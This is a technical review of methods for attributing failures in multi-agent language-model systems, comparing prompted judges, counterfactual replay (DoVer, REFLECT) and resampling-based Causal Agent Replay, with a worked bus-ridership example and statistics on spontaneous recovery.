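# Counterfactual replay and trained tracer models for finding the cause of failure in multi-agent language-model systems

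## Failed multi-agent runs, prompted judges and the idea of replay

A multi-agent language-model system is a program in which several language-model agents, each with its own role, instructions and tools, work on one task by passing messages to each other. Failure attribution means working out which agent caused such a system to fail, and at which point. Developers still do much of this by hand, and *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it takes from several minutes to tens of minutes per log. Attribution is difficult because one invented fact, misdirected message or bad tool call can spread through later rounds until the visible failure no longer shows where the problem began, as described in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems.

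Since 2025 researchers have tried to automate the search for a failure's cause by experiment. They restore a failed run to just before a suspect step, change that step, let the agents continue, and see whether the task now succeeds. In related work, researchers train a specialised model, called a tracer, on failures whose cause they already know, either from such replays or because they planted the error themselves.

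In an invented example, a user asks a small team of agents which of a city's bus lines gained the most passengers in 2025. At step 1, the orchestrator, the agent that plans and assigns work, asks a web searcher for the ridership table. At step 2, the searcher downloads a table from an archive page, but the table stops at 2024. The orchestrator forwards the file to a coder (step 3), the coder drafts a script (step 4) and the orchestrator approves it (step 5). At step 6, the coder runs the script, which crashes because the file has no 2025 column. Without the 2025 figures, the orchestrator answers "line 14" at step 7, but the correct answer is line 9.

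One complete attempt like this is called a run, and its record is called a trajectory or trace. A step is one turn by one agent. An outcome check determines whether the run succeeded. Here it compares the final answer with the correct one, but for a programming task it might be a set of tests.

### The decisive error

The crash at step 6 is the most noticeable event in the record, but the script was fine, so a developer who rewrites the coder's instructions because of the crash will probably fix nothing. The developer needs to find the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction alone would turn the failed run into a success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave this definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, and later work has largely kept it.

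In symbols, let τ be the trajectory, aₜ the action at step t, and Ω(τ) the outcome check, equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let R(τ, t, a′ₜ) be the run that results when a′ₜ replaces aₜ, everything before step t stays as it was, and the agents produce everything after it afresh. The steps that would have rescued a failed run form the set

C(τ) = { t : Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(R(τ, t, a′ₜ)) = 1 }

and the decisive error is the smallest t in that set. The responsible agent is the one that acted there. (Anyone checking this against the originals should watch the signs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues use 1 for failure. The convention here is that of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, whose printed equation swaps the two values although their algorithm has them the right way round.)

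In the bus example, correcting step 2 means the searcher fetches the current table. The script then runs and the answer is line 9, so step 2 belongs to the set. Step 6 may belong to it too, since an ideal coder would have checked the columns first and asked for a newer file. Step 2 is earlier, so the searcher is responsible.

The definition assumes an ideal correction, supplied by an imaginary oracle that always gives the perfect action. In a real experiment a person or a model has to write a′ₜ, and a poor correction can leave the run failing even when it is made at the step that caused the failure. A correction that reveals too much can put the blame on a sound step. If the orchestrator's first message had contained the exact address of the current table, the run would have succeeded, so under the definition step 1 is the decisive error, although nothing was wrong with it. Zhu and colleagues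 rule this out by counting a step only if it is also faulty in itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues require the model that writes their corrections to repair the local mistake without giving away the solution.

A run may also have no decisive error. Suppose the coder had confused passengers with ticket sales at step 4 and would do so again with the newer file. Correcting only the searcher's mistake would leave the wrong column in the script, and correcting only the coder's would leave the old file in place, so neither correction would rescue the run. Zhu and colleagues call a fault "trivial" when no replacement at that step would rescue the run. The term is misleading here because it covers not only slips that a later step corrected, but also serious errors in runs where another serious error would still cause failure.

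### Who&When and its prompted judges

Zhang, Yin and colleagues published their definition together with a benchmark, Who&When, on which most later methods have been scored. It holds 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems, on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two test sets for AI assistants. For 126 of the logs, an algorithm assembled a team to suit each question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that engineers designed for web browsing and file handling, and the longest has about 130 steps. The benchmark's label for these 58 logs, "hand-crafted", refers to the design of the team; the failures are real.

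Three annotators produced the labels over three rounds by reading the logs, without re-running anything. Zhu and colleagues point out that the annotation guide had annotators think first of the agent with the most serious mistake, which is slightly different from identifying the correction that would have rescued the run. Some of the labels conflict with the results of later replay experiments.

Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method correctly identifies the labelled agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it correctly identifies the labelled step. Identifying the step is much harder, because an agent may act many times in one run.

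The first methods on the benchmark were prompted judges, which are general language models that read the record of a failed run and identify the cause of failure without special training or re-running. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a judge. In the all-at-once version, the judge gets the whole log. In the step-by-step version, it gets the log one turn at a time, checks each turn for an error, and stops at the first turn it flags. In the binary-search version, it selects the half of the log that it identifies as containing the error, then repeats the process on that half.

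The best agent-level accuracy was 53.5 percent and the best step-level accuracy was 14.2 percent. The step-level figure is the average of four conditions for the step-by-step prompt with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model of the time: 25.51 and 15.31 percent on the automatically assembled teams, and 7.02 and 8.77 percent on Magentic-One. Picking a step at random scores 19.06 percent on the assembled teams and 4.16 percent on Magentic-One. The judge therefore did worse than random in one of the four conditions, and only a little better than random on the long Magentic-One logs.

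Those results date from 2025 and now matter mainly as history. *FALAT* (2026) proposes a search through the dependencies between steps. The strongest judge with a plain prompt in that paper, Claude Sonnet 4, found the failing step in 38.8 percent of the short logs and 18.9 percent of the long ones. The best configuration of the proposed method reached 46.0 and 29.1 percent. Its step-level accuracy on the long logs rose as high as 53.4 percent when an answer within five steps of the label counted as correct, which helps someone reading a hundred turns of text. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gave plain prompts to recent open and closed models and found that they still locate the failing step poorly, with no clear gain from size.

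One recurring mistake resembles the bus example. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the agents that judges most often blame wrongly, with verifiers and web surfers near the top. The paper's explanation is that these agents act where earlier mistakes first become visible, so the judge takes the symptom for the source. That is plausible, but the same agents are also among those most often at fault in the benchmark, and a judge that had merely learned which agents usually fail would make some of the same errors.

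### Why a reading is only a hypothesis

The record of the bus run contains an outdated file and a crash, but no run in which the file was current, so even a better judge could only guess, perhaps very well, whether the team would then have succeeded. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) state more generally that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it.

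In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the guess is wrong. They studied single coding agents rather than teams, on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Two agents built on open-weight models produced 47 and 60 usable failed runs. The researchers restarted the agent from intermediate points in each failed run and estimated the probability of success from each point. If a step caused the failure, that probability should fall there. They then asked four frontier models to name the mistake and checked whether the probability fell at the steps they named.

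For 66 percent of the labels, the probability of success did not drop at the named step. Only 7 of 188 answers identified the decisive step. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in 21 of 57 cases, and the newest judges found mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 runs that had succeeded. This last result is arguably the most instructive, because agents recover from many of their mistakes, and a judge prompted to find a mistake will usually find one even if it did not cause a failure.

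Shen and colleagues tested one kind of agent on one kind of task, and the share of misplaced labels may well differ for teams.

### Imagined counterfactuals

Several methods have the judge reason about the counterfactual run without executing it. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-stage prompt. The model first infers a hidden reason for the suspect action (for example, the searcher assumed that the archive page was up to date), then writes a minimal correction, and finally predicts the next three to five turns and whether the task would now succeed. Step-level accuracy on Who&When was 47.46 percent on the short logs and 29.31 percent on the long ones, compared with 16.67 and 12.07 percent for the plain prompt in the same experiments. According to the paper, an AI system called DeepScientist did about 95 percent of the work.

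RAFFLES splits the reasoning across several model calls. A judge proposes a step, and three evaluators check whether it is a fault, whether it is the earliest critical one and whether correcting it would change the outcome. A fourth, rule-based check compares the proposal with the log. The judge then tries again using their comments until their combined confidence is high enough or it reaches the round limit. With Claude Sonnet 4, this reached 51.59 and 27.59 percent. AgentLocate, by Xia and colleagues, also has evaluators review a judge, then fine-tunes the judge on the result. Xia and colleagues define the decisive error by an intervention but state that their judge does not carry it out.

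These scores are clearly better than those from plain prompting, but they measure agreement with annotators who also judged by reading the logs. The method also relies heavily on the imagined continuation. In the bus example, the model must guess that a current table exists, that the searcher can open it and that its column names suit the coder's script.

Xia and colleagues object that replay can give unstable conclusions, because changing one step often changes later prompts, tool results and coordination. But this instability comes from the agents themselves. A judge that reads one transcript avoids it only because the transcript doesn't show the other ways the run could have gone.

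### Replay, rerun and fault injection

*Counterfactual replay* executes the missing run. The experimenter restores the bus run to just before step 2, replaces the old table with the current one and lets the system continue. Step 1 is the prefix, which stays fixed. Everything after the changed step is the continuation, which the agents generate anew. The outcome has flipped if the replay succeeds where the original failed, or fails where the original succeeded.

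A *full rerun* restarts the task from the beginning, perhaps with a warning to the searcher about old files. The orchestrator may phrase its request differently, or the searcher may land on another page for reasons unrelated to the warning. If the answer then comes out right, the experimenter cannot tell whether the warning or some other change was responsible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark, raises this objection to methods that regenerate the whole trajectory, because the part before the edit can drift.

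*Fault injection* does the reverse, starting with a run that succeeded. The experimenter replaces the current table at step 2 with the outdated one and lets the agents continue. If the run now fails, the experimenter knows what caused the failure without needing an annotator. However, planted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own.

Replay is complicated because the same prefix can lead to different endings. A language model usually draws each piece of text at random from a range of likely ones, so the coder may write a different script from the same messages, which changes what the orchestrator reads next. Websites and tools can also respond differently between attempts, and a restored snapshot may lack some hidden part of the original state. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, therefore judges a step by how far it shifts the distribution of outcomes, rather than by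 a single ending.

The definition of the decisive error gives Ω(R(τ, t, a′ₜ)) a single value, but with real agents the outcome can vary between replays, so each outcome has a probability. Suppose the bus team still gets the right answer three times in ten with the outdated file, because the coder sometimes checks the columns and asks for a newer table. A correction that had no effect would then appear to fix the run three times in ten, and an experimenter who replayed it only once could easily blame the wrong agent.

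This kind of success, in a replay where nobody corrected anything, is called *spontaneous recovery*. A *placebo replay* measures it by restoring the run to the same step, leaving the original action unchanged, and letting the agents continue. If the placebo succeeds about as often as the corrected replay, there is no evidence that the correction helped.

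## DoVer and REFLECT: testing a suspected step by editing it and re-running

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, turned to replay after finding many of the Who&When labels hard to defend. They re-read 29 of the Magentic-One logs, all on questions from GAIA, and judged the label uncertain in 14, or about 48 percent. They set aside one more log because its question has two readings. The benchmark's own annotators had at first disagreed on about 20 percent of the labels and had reported doubts about 15 to 30 percent, well below the share that *DoVer* found uncertain.

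Nine of the 14 logs contain several attempts at the task. Magentic-One's orchestrator writes a plan, has the other agents carry it out, and writes a new plan when they get stuck. Ma and colleagues call each plan and the steps that carry it out a *trial*. One log has four trials. Its question starts from a picture that NASA posted in the first week of August 2015 and leads to the architects of a building in Chicago. The web surfer first scrolled through the picture archive, then tried the archive's calendar, then went back to scrolling and thought of working out the web address from its pattern. While it was trying this, a content filter blocked a call to the language model and the run ended. The labeled step is 32, in the first trial, where the web surfer did not scroll to the bottom of the page as instructed. That may well be an error, but the later trials were new chances to succeed and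 had their own problems.

In five logs, two agents share the fault. In the calendar trial of the same run, the orchestrator told the web surfer to click on a year control that did not exist. The web surfer clicked on something unrelated without reporting that the control was missing, so it would be arbitrary to blame only one of them. In seven logs, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled step, which they attributed to differences between annotators. Some logs have more than one of these problems.

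They then scored two prompted judges, with a prompt that numbered the steps and repeated the annotators' guidance. On the 15 logs with firm labels, GPT-4o named the labelled step in 44 percent of its answers and GPT-5 in 53 percent. On the 14 uncertain logs, the figures were 24 and 7 percent. (One sentence in the appendix has the direction reversed, apparently by mistake.)

Doubtful labels probably explain part of this gap, but I would not put all of it down to them.

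In 5 of the 15 firm logs, the label marks the step where a content filter blocked a model call, which is easy to spot. A judge also has more wrong steps to choose from in a run with four trials. Ma and colleagues came to suspect the labels by comparing them with the judges' answers, which may have made them readier to doubt a label that the judges had missed. The sample is also small. With three answers per log, GPT-5's 7 percent is 3 answers out of 42.

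### From a failed log to an edited run

DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", tests a suspected step by making an edit there and checking whether the run then succeeds, instead of checking whether the step matches a label. It has four stages.

DoVer first has a language model mark the steps in the log where the orchestrator made a plan or substantially revised it, then cuts the log into trials at those points. A text search would often be enough in Magentic-One, where plans tend to open with the same phrase, but a model can also find plans in systems that have no fixed wording. Cutting the log gives the next model call less text to reason about and lets DoVer run a separate experiment on each trial.

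For each trial, a model then summarises what the agents planned and did, and names an agent, a step and a reason for the failure. The model is a prompted judge that is given the correct answer to the task. Its guess doesn't have to be right, because the replay tests it.

Another model call writes the edit, using the task, the correct answer, the diagnosis, the suspected step and the two steps before it. DoVer instructs the model to keep the change small and not to give away the answer. It edits only what the orchestrator writes, either its plan or its instructions to another agent. If the diagnosis is that the web surfer caused the failure, DoVer rewrites the orchestrator's message to that agent. This restriction makes the method easier to apply to other systems, but it also means DoVer cannot give an agent a missing tool.

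In the last stage, DoVer restores the run to the edited step and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

The bus run from the earlier example has one plan and therefore one trial. Suppose the judge mistakes the crash for the cause of the failure and blames the coder at step 6. DoVer might then rewrite the orchestrator's approval at step 5 to tell the coder to check the file's columns first and ask for a newer file if 2025 is missing.

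### Checkpoints taken over from AGDebugger

Resuming a run in the middle requires restoring each agent's state as well as the messages. That state includes the agent's record of what it has already sent to the language model and, if the agent browses the web, its browsing history. DoVer's method of saving and restoring all this comes from AGDebugger, a tool for debugging agent teams by hand. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's interface, which shows the messages between agents and lets a developer pause the team, send a new message to one agent or to all of them, and process queued messages one at a time. The developer can also reset the team to an earlier point in the conversation, edit a message there and continue.

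Ma and colleagues automated that last function. Their version saves a checkpoint at every step, loads one from a failed run, changes the message at the chosen step and resumes the run. The published Who&When logs contain messages but no checkpoints, so they had to rerun the tasks to collect new failures. DoVer's results therefore come from new runs of the benchmark's questions, not from its labelled logs, and cannot show which of the 14 uncertain labels were right.

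The researchers also tried DoVer on MathChat, a group of agents built on the AG2 framework that solve mathematics problems in a shared conversation. AG2 had no checkpoints, so they added code that saves the conversation, every agent's configuration and the language model's settings after each turn. MathChat has no browser or other outside state to restore. The work took one engineer, using an AI coding assistant, a few days and about a thousand lines of code. The agents in both systems act one after the other, and DoVer would need further work for teams whose agents act at the same time.

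### Verdicts and results

DoVer turns the three replays of an edit into one of four verdicts. It counts the diagnosis as *validated* if at least two replays succeed. Otherwise, a model judges whether the agents actually carried out the edit and how much further they got than in the original run. It measures this in milestones, up to five intermediate results that a model extracts from a human solution to the task. If K is the number of milestones, then

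progress = (milestones reached after the edit − milestones reached in the original run) / K

The diagnosis is *partially validated* if, in at least two of the three replays, the agents carried out the edit and gained 20 percent of the milestones (one in five). It is *refuted* if they carried out the edit at least twice but gained no more than 20 percent. A gain of exactly 20 percent fits both descriptions. All other cases are *inconclusive*, including many in which the agents did not follow the edit.

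The experiments used four sets of tasks: two from Who&When, one of 45 further questions from GAIA's easiest level, and GSMPlus, a set of math word problems that the researchers ran on MathChat. GPT-4o powered the agents and wrote the edits, and GPT-5 judged progress and supplied the verdicts.

| | Who&When: AssistantBench | Who&When: GAIA | GAIA Level 1 | GSMPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 28 | 29 | 45 | 2,400 |
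| Failed runs | 26 | 26 | 26 | 214 |
| Failed runs with an edit | 23 | 25 | 25 | 141 |
| Edited trials | 72 | 99 | 63 | 198 |
| Replays that succeeded | 17.6% | 17.6% | 27.5% | 49.0% |
| Average progress | 0% | 8.8% | 15.7% | not measured |
| Validated | 15.3% | 16.2% | 34.9% | not reported |
| Partially validated | 4.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% | not reported |
| Refuted | 13.9% | 21.2% | 23.8% | not reported |
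| Inconclusive | 66.7% | 57.6% | 28.6% | not reported |

The success rates are calculated per replay, not per task. They also exclude failed runs for which DoVer produced no edit because the model wrongly concluded that nobody had made a mistake. On GSMPlus, this removed 73 of the 214 failures.

The share of inconclusive results ranges from 29 to 67 percent and is larger than that of any other outcome on both Who&When sets. Ma and colleagues attribute most of it to things that the web surfer and other agents cannot do, however well the orchestrator instructs them.

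DoVer does not depend much on the model that writes the edits. On the Who&When GAIA questions, it reached 16.9 percent with the open-weight Qwen3-32B, compared with 17.6 percent with GPT-4o. The much smaller Qwen3-8B reached 11.3 percent, or 14.3 percent with three worked examples in the prompt.

Ma and colleagues also compared DoVer with two self-correction methods. In the first, modelled on Self-Refine, the language model criticises the final answer with the whole log in view and then writes a new one. In the second, modelled on CRITIC, the agents receive the criticism as an extra message and work for one more round. Neither method rescued any of the 26 failed runs on the Who&When GAIA questions. The researchers think that by the end of a long run the agents have strayed too far for a last correction to help.

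That is plausible, but the comparison favors DoVer. It edited about four trials per run and replayed each edit three times, so a typical task got about twelve new attempts, while the other methods got one. DoVer's agents also restarted from the middle of the run, where they could take a different path even if the edit didn't help. The same twelve replays without edits would have been a more informative baseline.

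### Two edits that failed

One GAIA question asks when the Tri-Rail commuter train that carried the most passengers on May 27, 2019 was due in Pompano Beach, Florida. DoVer's judge decided that the web surfer had failed to find a data file, although the web surfer had already opened it. The edit told the web surfer to open that file. The agents did so and still failed, so DoVer marked the diagnosis as refuted.

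The verdict is right, but a careful reader could have reached it from the log without a replay. The edit also called for something that had already happened, so it changed almost nothing, and its failure is weak evidence about whether a better edit at the same step would have worked.

For the other question, the agents have to find the number of the NASA award that supported a researcher named R. G. Arendt. They need to open a June 2023 *Universe Today* article, follow a link at the bottom to a scientific paper, and look for the award there. DoVer's diagnosis was that the orchestrator had kept planning and never set the web surfer to work. The edit told the web surfer to jump to the bottom of the article and look for links to research. But the web surfer had no command for jumping to the bottom, so it scrolled down one screen and never reached the links. DoVer marked the result as inconclusive.

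Here the inconclusive verdict keeps a diagnosis from being rejected for the wrong reason. It also led Ma and colleagues to give the web surfer a command for scrolling to the bottom and to fix its handling of PDF files. After these changes, DoVer's edits solved this task and two others that had been inconclusive. They do not report whether the improved web surfer would have solved the three tasks without any edit.

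### How often a useless edit passes

Ma and colleagues replayed each edit three times to reduce the influence of chance. But they report no replays without an edit, in either the main experiments or the appendices, so readers can't tell how many of the successes would have happened anyway.

The two-of-three rule gives some protection. Let p be the rate of spontaneous recovery. An edit with no effect then passes with probability

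3p²(1 − p) + p³

where the first term covers exactly two successes and the second covers three. If p is 10 percent, a useless edit passes 2.8 percent of the time. At 20 percent it passes 10.4 percent of the time, and at 30 percent, 21.6 percent. A single replay would let it through at the full rate p, so the rule clearly helps when recovery is rare.

It helps less when a run has several trials. Runs on the Who&When GAIA questions average about four. If all four edits are useless and they pass or fail independently, the probability that at least one passes is 11, 36 or 62 percent for the same three values of p.

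The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every run. If a fifth of the runs recover half the time and the others never do, the average is still 10 percent, but useless edits pass 10 percent of the time instead of 2.8 percent. DoVer's successes cluster in this way. On the Who&When GAIA questions, 16.2 percent of edits passed, whereas about 8 percent would have passed if every replay had had the same 17.6 percent chance of success. Either good edits in some trials or a few easy tasks would produce this pattern.

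On the web tasks, spontaneous recovery was probably well below 30 percent, because even the edited replays succeeded only 17.6 percent of the time on the Who&When questions. With Qwen3-8B's edits they succeeded 11.3 percent of the time, which suggests an even lower upper limit, unless those edits did more harm than good. A replay might succeed without help from the edit if it happened not to trigger the content filter, which blocked a model call in 12 of the 29 published GAIA logs, according to Ma and colleagues' notes.

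In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) later ran the missing control on the same two agent systems. They restored runs to points where an agent had made a local mistake, then continued each once with the original step and once with a correction. On MathChat with GSMPlus problems, 42.1 percent of the failed runs succeeded with the original step and 49.4 percent with the correction, a difference of 7.3 percentage points (95 percent interval −3.0 to 17.7). On Magentic-One with GAIA questions, the rates were 2.7 and 7.6 percent, and the interval for the difference also includes zero.

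Huang and colleagues did not use DoVer's runs. They corrected mistakes they had judged not to be decisive, and where they had too few suitable runs, they generated new ones with another model, Qwen3.6-27B. Even so, their result makes it hard to attribute DoVer's 49.0 percent on GSMPlus to its edits. With p at 42.1 percent, a useless edit would pass the two-of-three rule 38 percent of the time. The web results look less affected by this problem, since spontaneous recovery seems to be rare there.

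In the same experiment, Huang and colleagues restored successful Magentic-One runs and re-ran them without changes, and only 36.7 percent succeeded again. If a perfect correction made a failed run only as likely to succeed as these, it would pass the two-of-three rule about 31 percent of the time. A failed DoVer replay on this system is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was wrong.

### An edit can work at a step that was not the error

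If an edit repeatedly succeeds in replay and placebos from the same step always fail, the edit does rescue the run, but the original step may still have been sound.

In the bus run, the diagnosis is that the coder caused the failure at step 6. The edit at step 5 adds an instruction for the coder to check the columns and ask for a newer file. If the team then answers "line 9", DoVer marks the diagnosis as validated. But the searcher had already downloaded the outdated table at step 2, and the edit would work because it added a safeguard that caught this mistake. To find the decisive error, the experimenter would also have to test the earlier steps.

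DoVer's own example of a validated diagnosis has a similar ambiguity. On the question about NASA's picture, the judge blamed the web surfer for scrolling aimlessly despite clear guidance. DoVer changed the orchestrator's instruction, telling the surfer to search the archive for the first week of August 2015 and look for certain keywords. The team then found the city, the building and the architects. The new strategy worked, but since DoVer changed the instruction, the result is equally good evidence that the original instruction was at fault.

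Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each rescue the same failed task, so they chose to measure repair rather than agreement with a single labelled step. This is sensible for a developer who wants a working system, but it doesn't establish which agent needs improvement. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark that also measures spontaneous recovery, likewise gives credit for an effective intervention, even if the intervention doesn't target the earliest cause of the failure.

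The rule is also a poor way to choose between edits. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, define the *net gain* of a repair as

R = p(h, a′) − p(h, a)

Here h is the history up to the step, a is the original action, a′ is its replacement, and p is the probability that the run succeeds from there. Subtracting p(h, a) removes the successes that rerunning the original action would have produced. Liao and Liang tested DoVer's rule and two others that accept an edit after one successful replay in two simulated environments, a small grid world and a text-based household. These rules lowered the probability of success by between 0.23 and 0.58 compared with picking the repair that did best in the agent's own replays, because they do not rank the edits they accept. The loss may be smaller elsewhere, since the experiments used single agents and only included failures where some repair was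 known to help.

Liao and Liang also found that the best step to repair depends on which model continues the run. In one household task, the same action, going to the fridge, was the best repair at step 0 for a model with 7 billion parameters and at step 20 for a model with 14 billion. The larger model already succeeded from step 0 without help. DoVer avoids this problem because GPT-4o powers the agents in both the original run and the replay. But the finding means that a step is decisive only for a particular team of agents. For example, the searcher's outdated table might have done no harm in a team whose coder always checked its columns.

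### REFLECT: using the replay to revise the diagnosis

DoVer's experiments stop once a diagnosis has passed or failed. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the replay to improve the diagnosis. It addresses *silent failures*, in which an agent finishes without any visible breakdown but gets the answer wrong.

A language model called the auditor first examines the record and names a suspect step. REFLECT then writes a patch specific to that diagnosis and replays the run with it. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the patch is a repair message that REFLECT inserts into the recorded conversation before the agent continues. If the replay succeeds where the original run failed, REFLECT uses the contrast between the two runs as evidence for the final attribution.

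The bus run shows why comparing the failed and repaired runs might help. Suppose the auditor attributes the failure to the coder, and the patch adds an instruction to check the columns. In the repaired run, the coder finds that 2025 is missing, the searcher fetches a newer table, and the same kind of script now works. An auditor that compares the two runs can identify the table as the important difference and may attribute the failure to step 2 instead, whereas DoVer would have stopped at the coder.

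Lin and colleagues tested REFLECT on four error-location benchmarks made up of multi-step reasoning tasks from different domains. On all four, it was more accurate than the other methods that used the same auditor, so a stronger model cannot explain the advantage. The gains were largest on records of structured tool use, possibly because a wrong tool call is easier to correct precisely than a vague piece of reasoning. REFLECT could also give usable locations without the correct answer, whereas DoVer includes the correct answer in the prompts that produce its diagnoses and edits.

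Unlike DoVer, REFLECT has controls. Besides a placebo, it uses a wrong-step control, which puts the repair at a step other than the suspected one. If the run recovers there too, the message may contain enough information to rescue the run from many places, so the flip is weak evidence that the suspected step caused the failure. But recovery at another step doesn't rule out the suspected one. In the bus run, a message that the table is out of date could help at step 3, 4 or 5, because the team can still fetch a new one at any of those points, and step 2 would be just as responsible for the failure.

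Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that the patched replay runs at temperature 0 and the controls at 0.2, which also complicates the comparison. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. A difference between the patched replay and the placebo may therefore come partly from the temperature. If the original run used a higher temperature, lowering it to 0 could change the outcome even without the patch.

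A repair that works at temperature 0 may also help less when the agent normally runs with more randomness. Liao and Liang tested this with agents running at temperature 0.7, on failures they had not selected for being repairable. In the household environment, choosing repairs by a replay at temperature 0 lowered the probability of success by 0.08 to 0.13, compared with choosing by the agent's own replays at its usual temperature. In a simulated online shop, it lowered reward by 0.06 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

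A chance flip could do more harm in REFLECT than in DoVer, because the auditor would treat it as evidence and might drop a correct diagnosis or gain confidence in a wrong one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that neither paper reports how often a restored run agrees with the original without any edit, and that Lin and colleagues do not state how REFLECT restores the earlier state. For an agent that only exchanges messages, restoring the recorded conversation may be nearly enough. If the agent has also changed files or a database, going back in the conversation does not undo those changes, so the repaired run may start with data the failed run already altered.

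## Causal Agent Replay: measuring how much each step changes the outcome

DoVer and REFLECT have a model write a better version of the suspected step, so a replay may fail because the edit was bad. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*, from June 2026, does not require an edit. It can instead restore the run to just before a step, have the same model choose again from the same messages, and let the run continue. After many repetitions, the share of runs that succeed indicates how much the failure depended on what happened from that step on.

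### A run as a chain of random choices

Causal Agent Replay, or CAR, writes a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

The state sₖ is the agent's full input at step k, including its instructions, tool descriptions and the full message history. The action aₖ is a random draw from the policy π(· | sₖ), which is the language model with its usual sampling. The observation oₖ is what the tool returns, and the outcome score y is a number between 0 and 1 computed by a function the developer supplies. At step 2 of the bus run, the action is opening the archive page and the observation is the table that stops at 2024.

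Shah treats this as a *structural causal model*, in which each quantity depends on earlier ones and on chance. An experimenter can then set one quantity by hand and let the rest follow. CAR has five ways of doing this:

| Intervention | What changes | At step 2 of the bus run |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | The same model draws the action again | The searcher picks a page again, possibly the same one |
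| do_action | The experimenter sets the action | The searcher opens the current table |
| do_observation | The experimenter replaces the tool's result | The searcher opens the archive page, but the table there includes 2025 |
| do_context | The experimenter edits the history | The orchestrator's request now warns about old files |
| do_policy | Another model takes over from this step | A stronger model does the search and everything after it |

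The decisive error is defined using do_action with an ideal action, while CAR assigns blame using do_resample, and the two can disagree completely. Suppose the archive page is always the first search result and the searcher always opens the first result. Resampling step 2 a hundred times changes nothing, so its measured effect is zero, even though opening the right page would make the run succeed.

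Redrawing therefore misses mistakes that an agent makes every time, and those are often the ones a developer most wants to find. But it needs neither the correct answer nor a model to write the correction, so the solution cannot leak into the replay.

Unlike a placebo replay, do_resample also redraws the suspected step itself.

### The single-step estimate and its confound

For each step k, CAR keeps the earlier steps fixed, resamples step k and everything after it, and repeats this K times. It reports the share of bad outcomes with a Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions that works reasonably well in small samples. For the change from the original run, it reports a bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the recorded outcomes. If 6 of 20 replays of a failed run succeed, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 15 to 52 percent. If none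 succeed, it runs from 0 to 16 percent.

A shortened version of the bus run shows the problem with this estimate. The orchestrator asks for the 2025 table (step 1), the searcher downloads the outdated one (step 2), and the coder computes the answer from it (step 3). Suppose the searcher would find the current table 60 percent of the time however the orchestrator worded the request, and the coder never checks the file. Redrawing step 2 rescues 60 percent of the runs, but so does redrawing step 1, because the searcher then searches again too. The estimate therefore gives the request as large an effect as the search, even though the request made no difference to the outcome.

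Shah answers this with a *point-of-commitment* rule, which assigns responsibility to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing step 3 never prevents the failure in this example, so the rule correctly identifies step 2 as responsible.

Another way to separate the steps is to subtract a placebo. Let Vₜ be the probability that the run succeeds if the agents continue from the end of step t. Redrawing step k gives success with probability Vₖ₋₁, and a placebo replay of step k gives success with probability Vₖ. Shen and colleagues use the difference:

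Δₖ = Vₖ₋₁ − Vₖ

In the example, V₀ and V₁ are 0.6, while V₂ and V₃ are 0. The drops are 0, 0.6 and 0, so the searcher accounts for the whole loss. In any failed run, the drops add up to V₀, the chance of success at the start. A negative drop means that the step raised the chance of success.

The two approaches give different results if the coder sometimes notices the problem. Suppose it checks the file 30 percent of the time and then gets a newer one. Redrawing step 1 or 2 now rescues 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72 percent of runs, and redrawing step 3 rescues 30 percent. The point-of-commitment rule assigns all the blame to the coder. But the drops in the rescue rate after steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.42 and 0.30, so the searcher's choice at step 2 reduced the chance of success more than the coder's step did.

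The rule's result also depends on the number of replays. If the coder checks the file only 5 percent of the time, 20 replays of step 3 will usually produce at most one success. Even three successes are too few for the usual bootstrap interval to exclude zero, so the searcher gets the blame. With 400 replays, about 20 would succeed and the blame would move to the coder, even though the agents are the same. Shen and colleagues avoid this by placing the *point of no return* at the first step from which the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the chance of success stays at or below 15 percent.

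Redrawing or dropping a step can also change other agents' later choices, so neither method isolates the step's direct effect. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits an action's total effect into a part that passes through later agents' actions and a part that passes through the environment. To isolate the direct effect, CAR would have to use the same random draws in both versions of the run. Shah leaves this for later work because random draws are hard to match once the two conversations have diverged.

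### Three definitions that can blame three agents

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, introduced a benchmark called TraceElephant with a third definition. It contains 220 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and a single coding agent, and it records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. The label marks the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

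t\* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t fails

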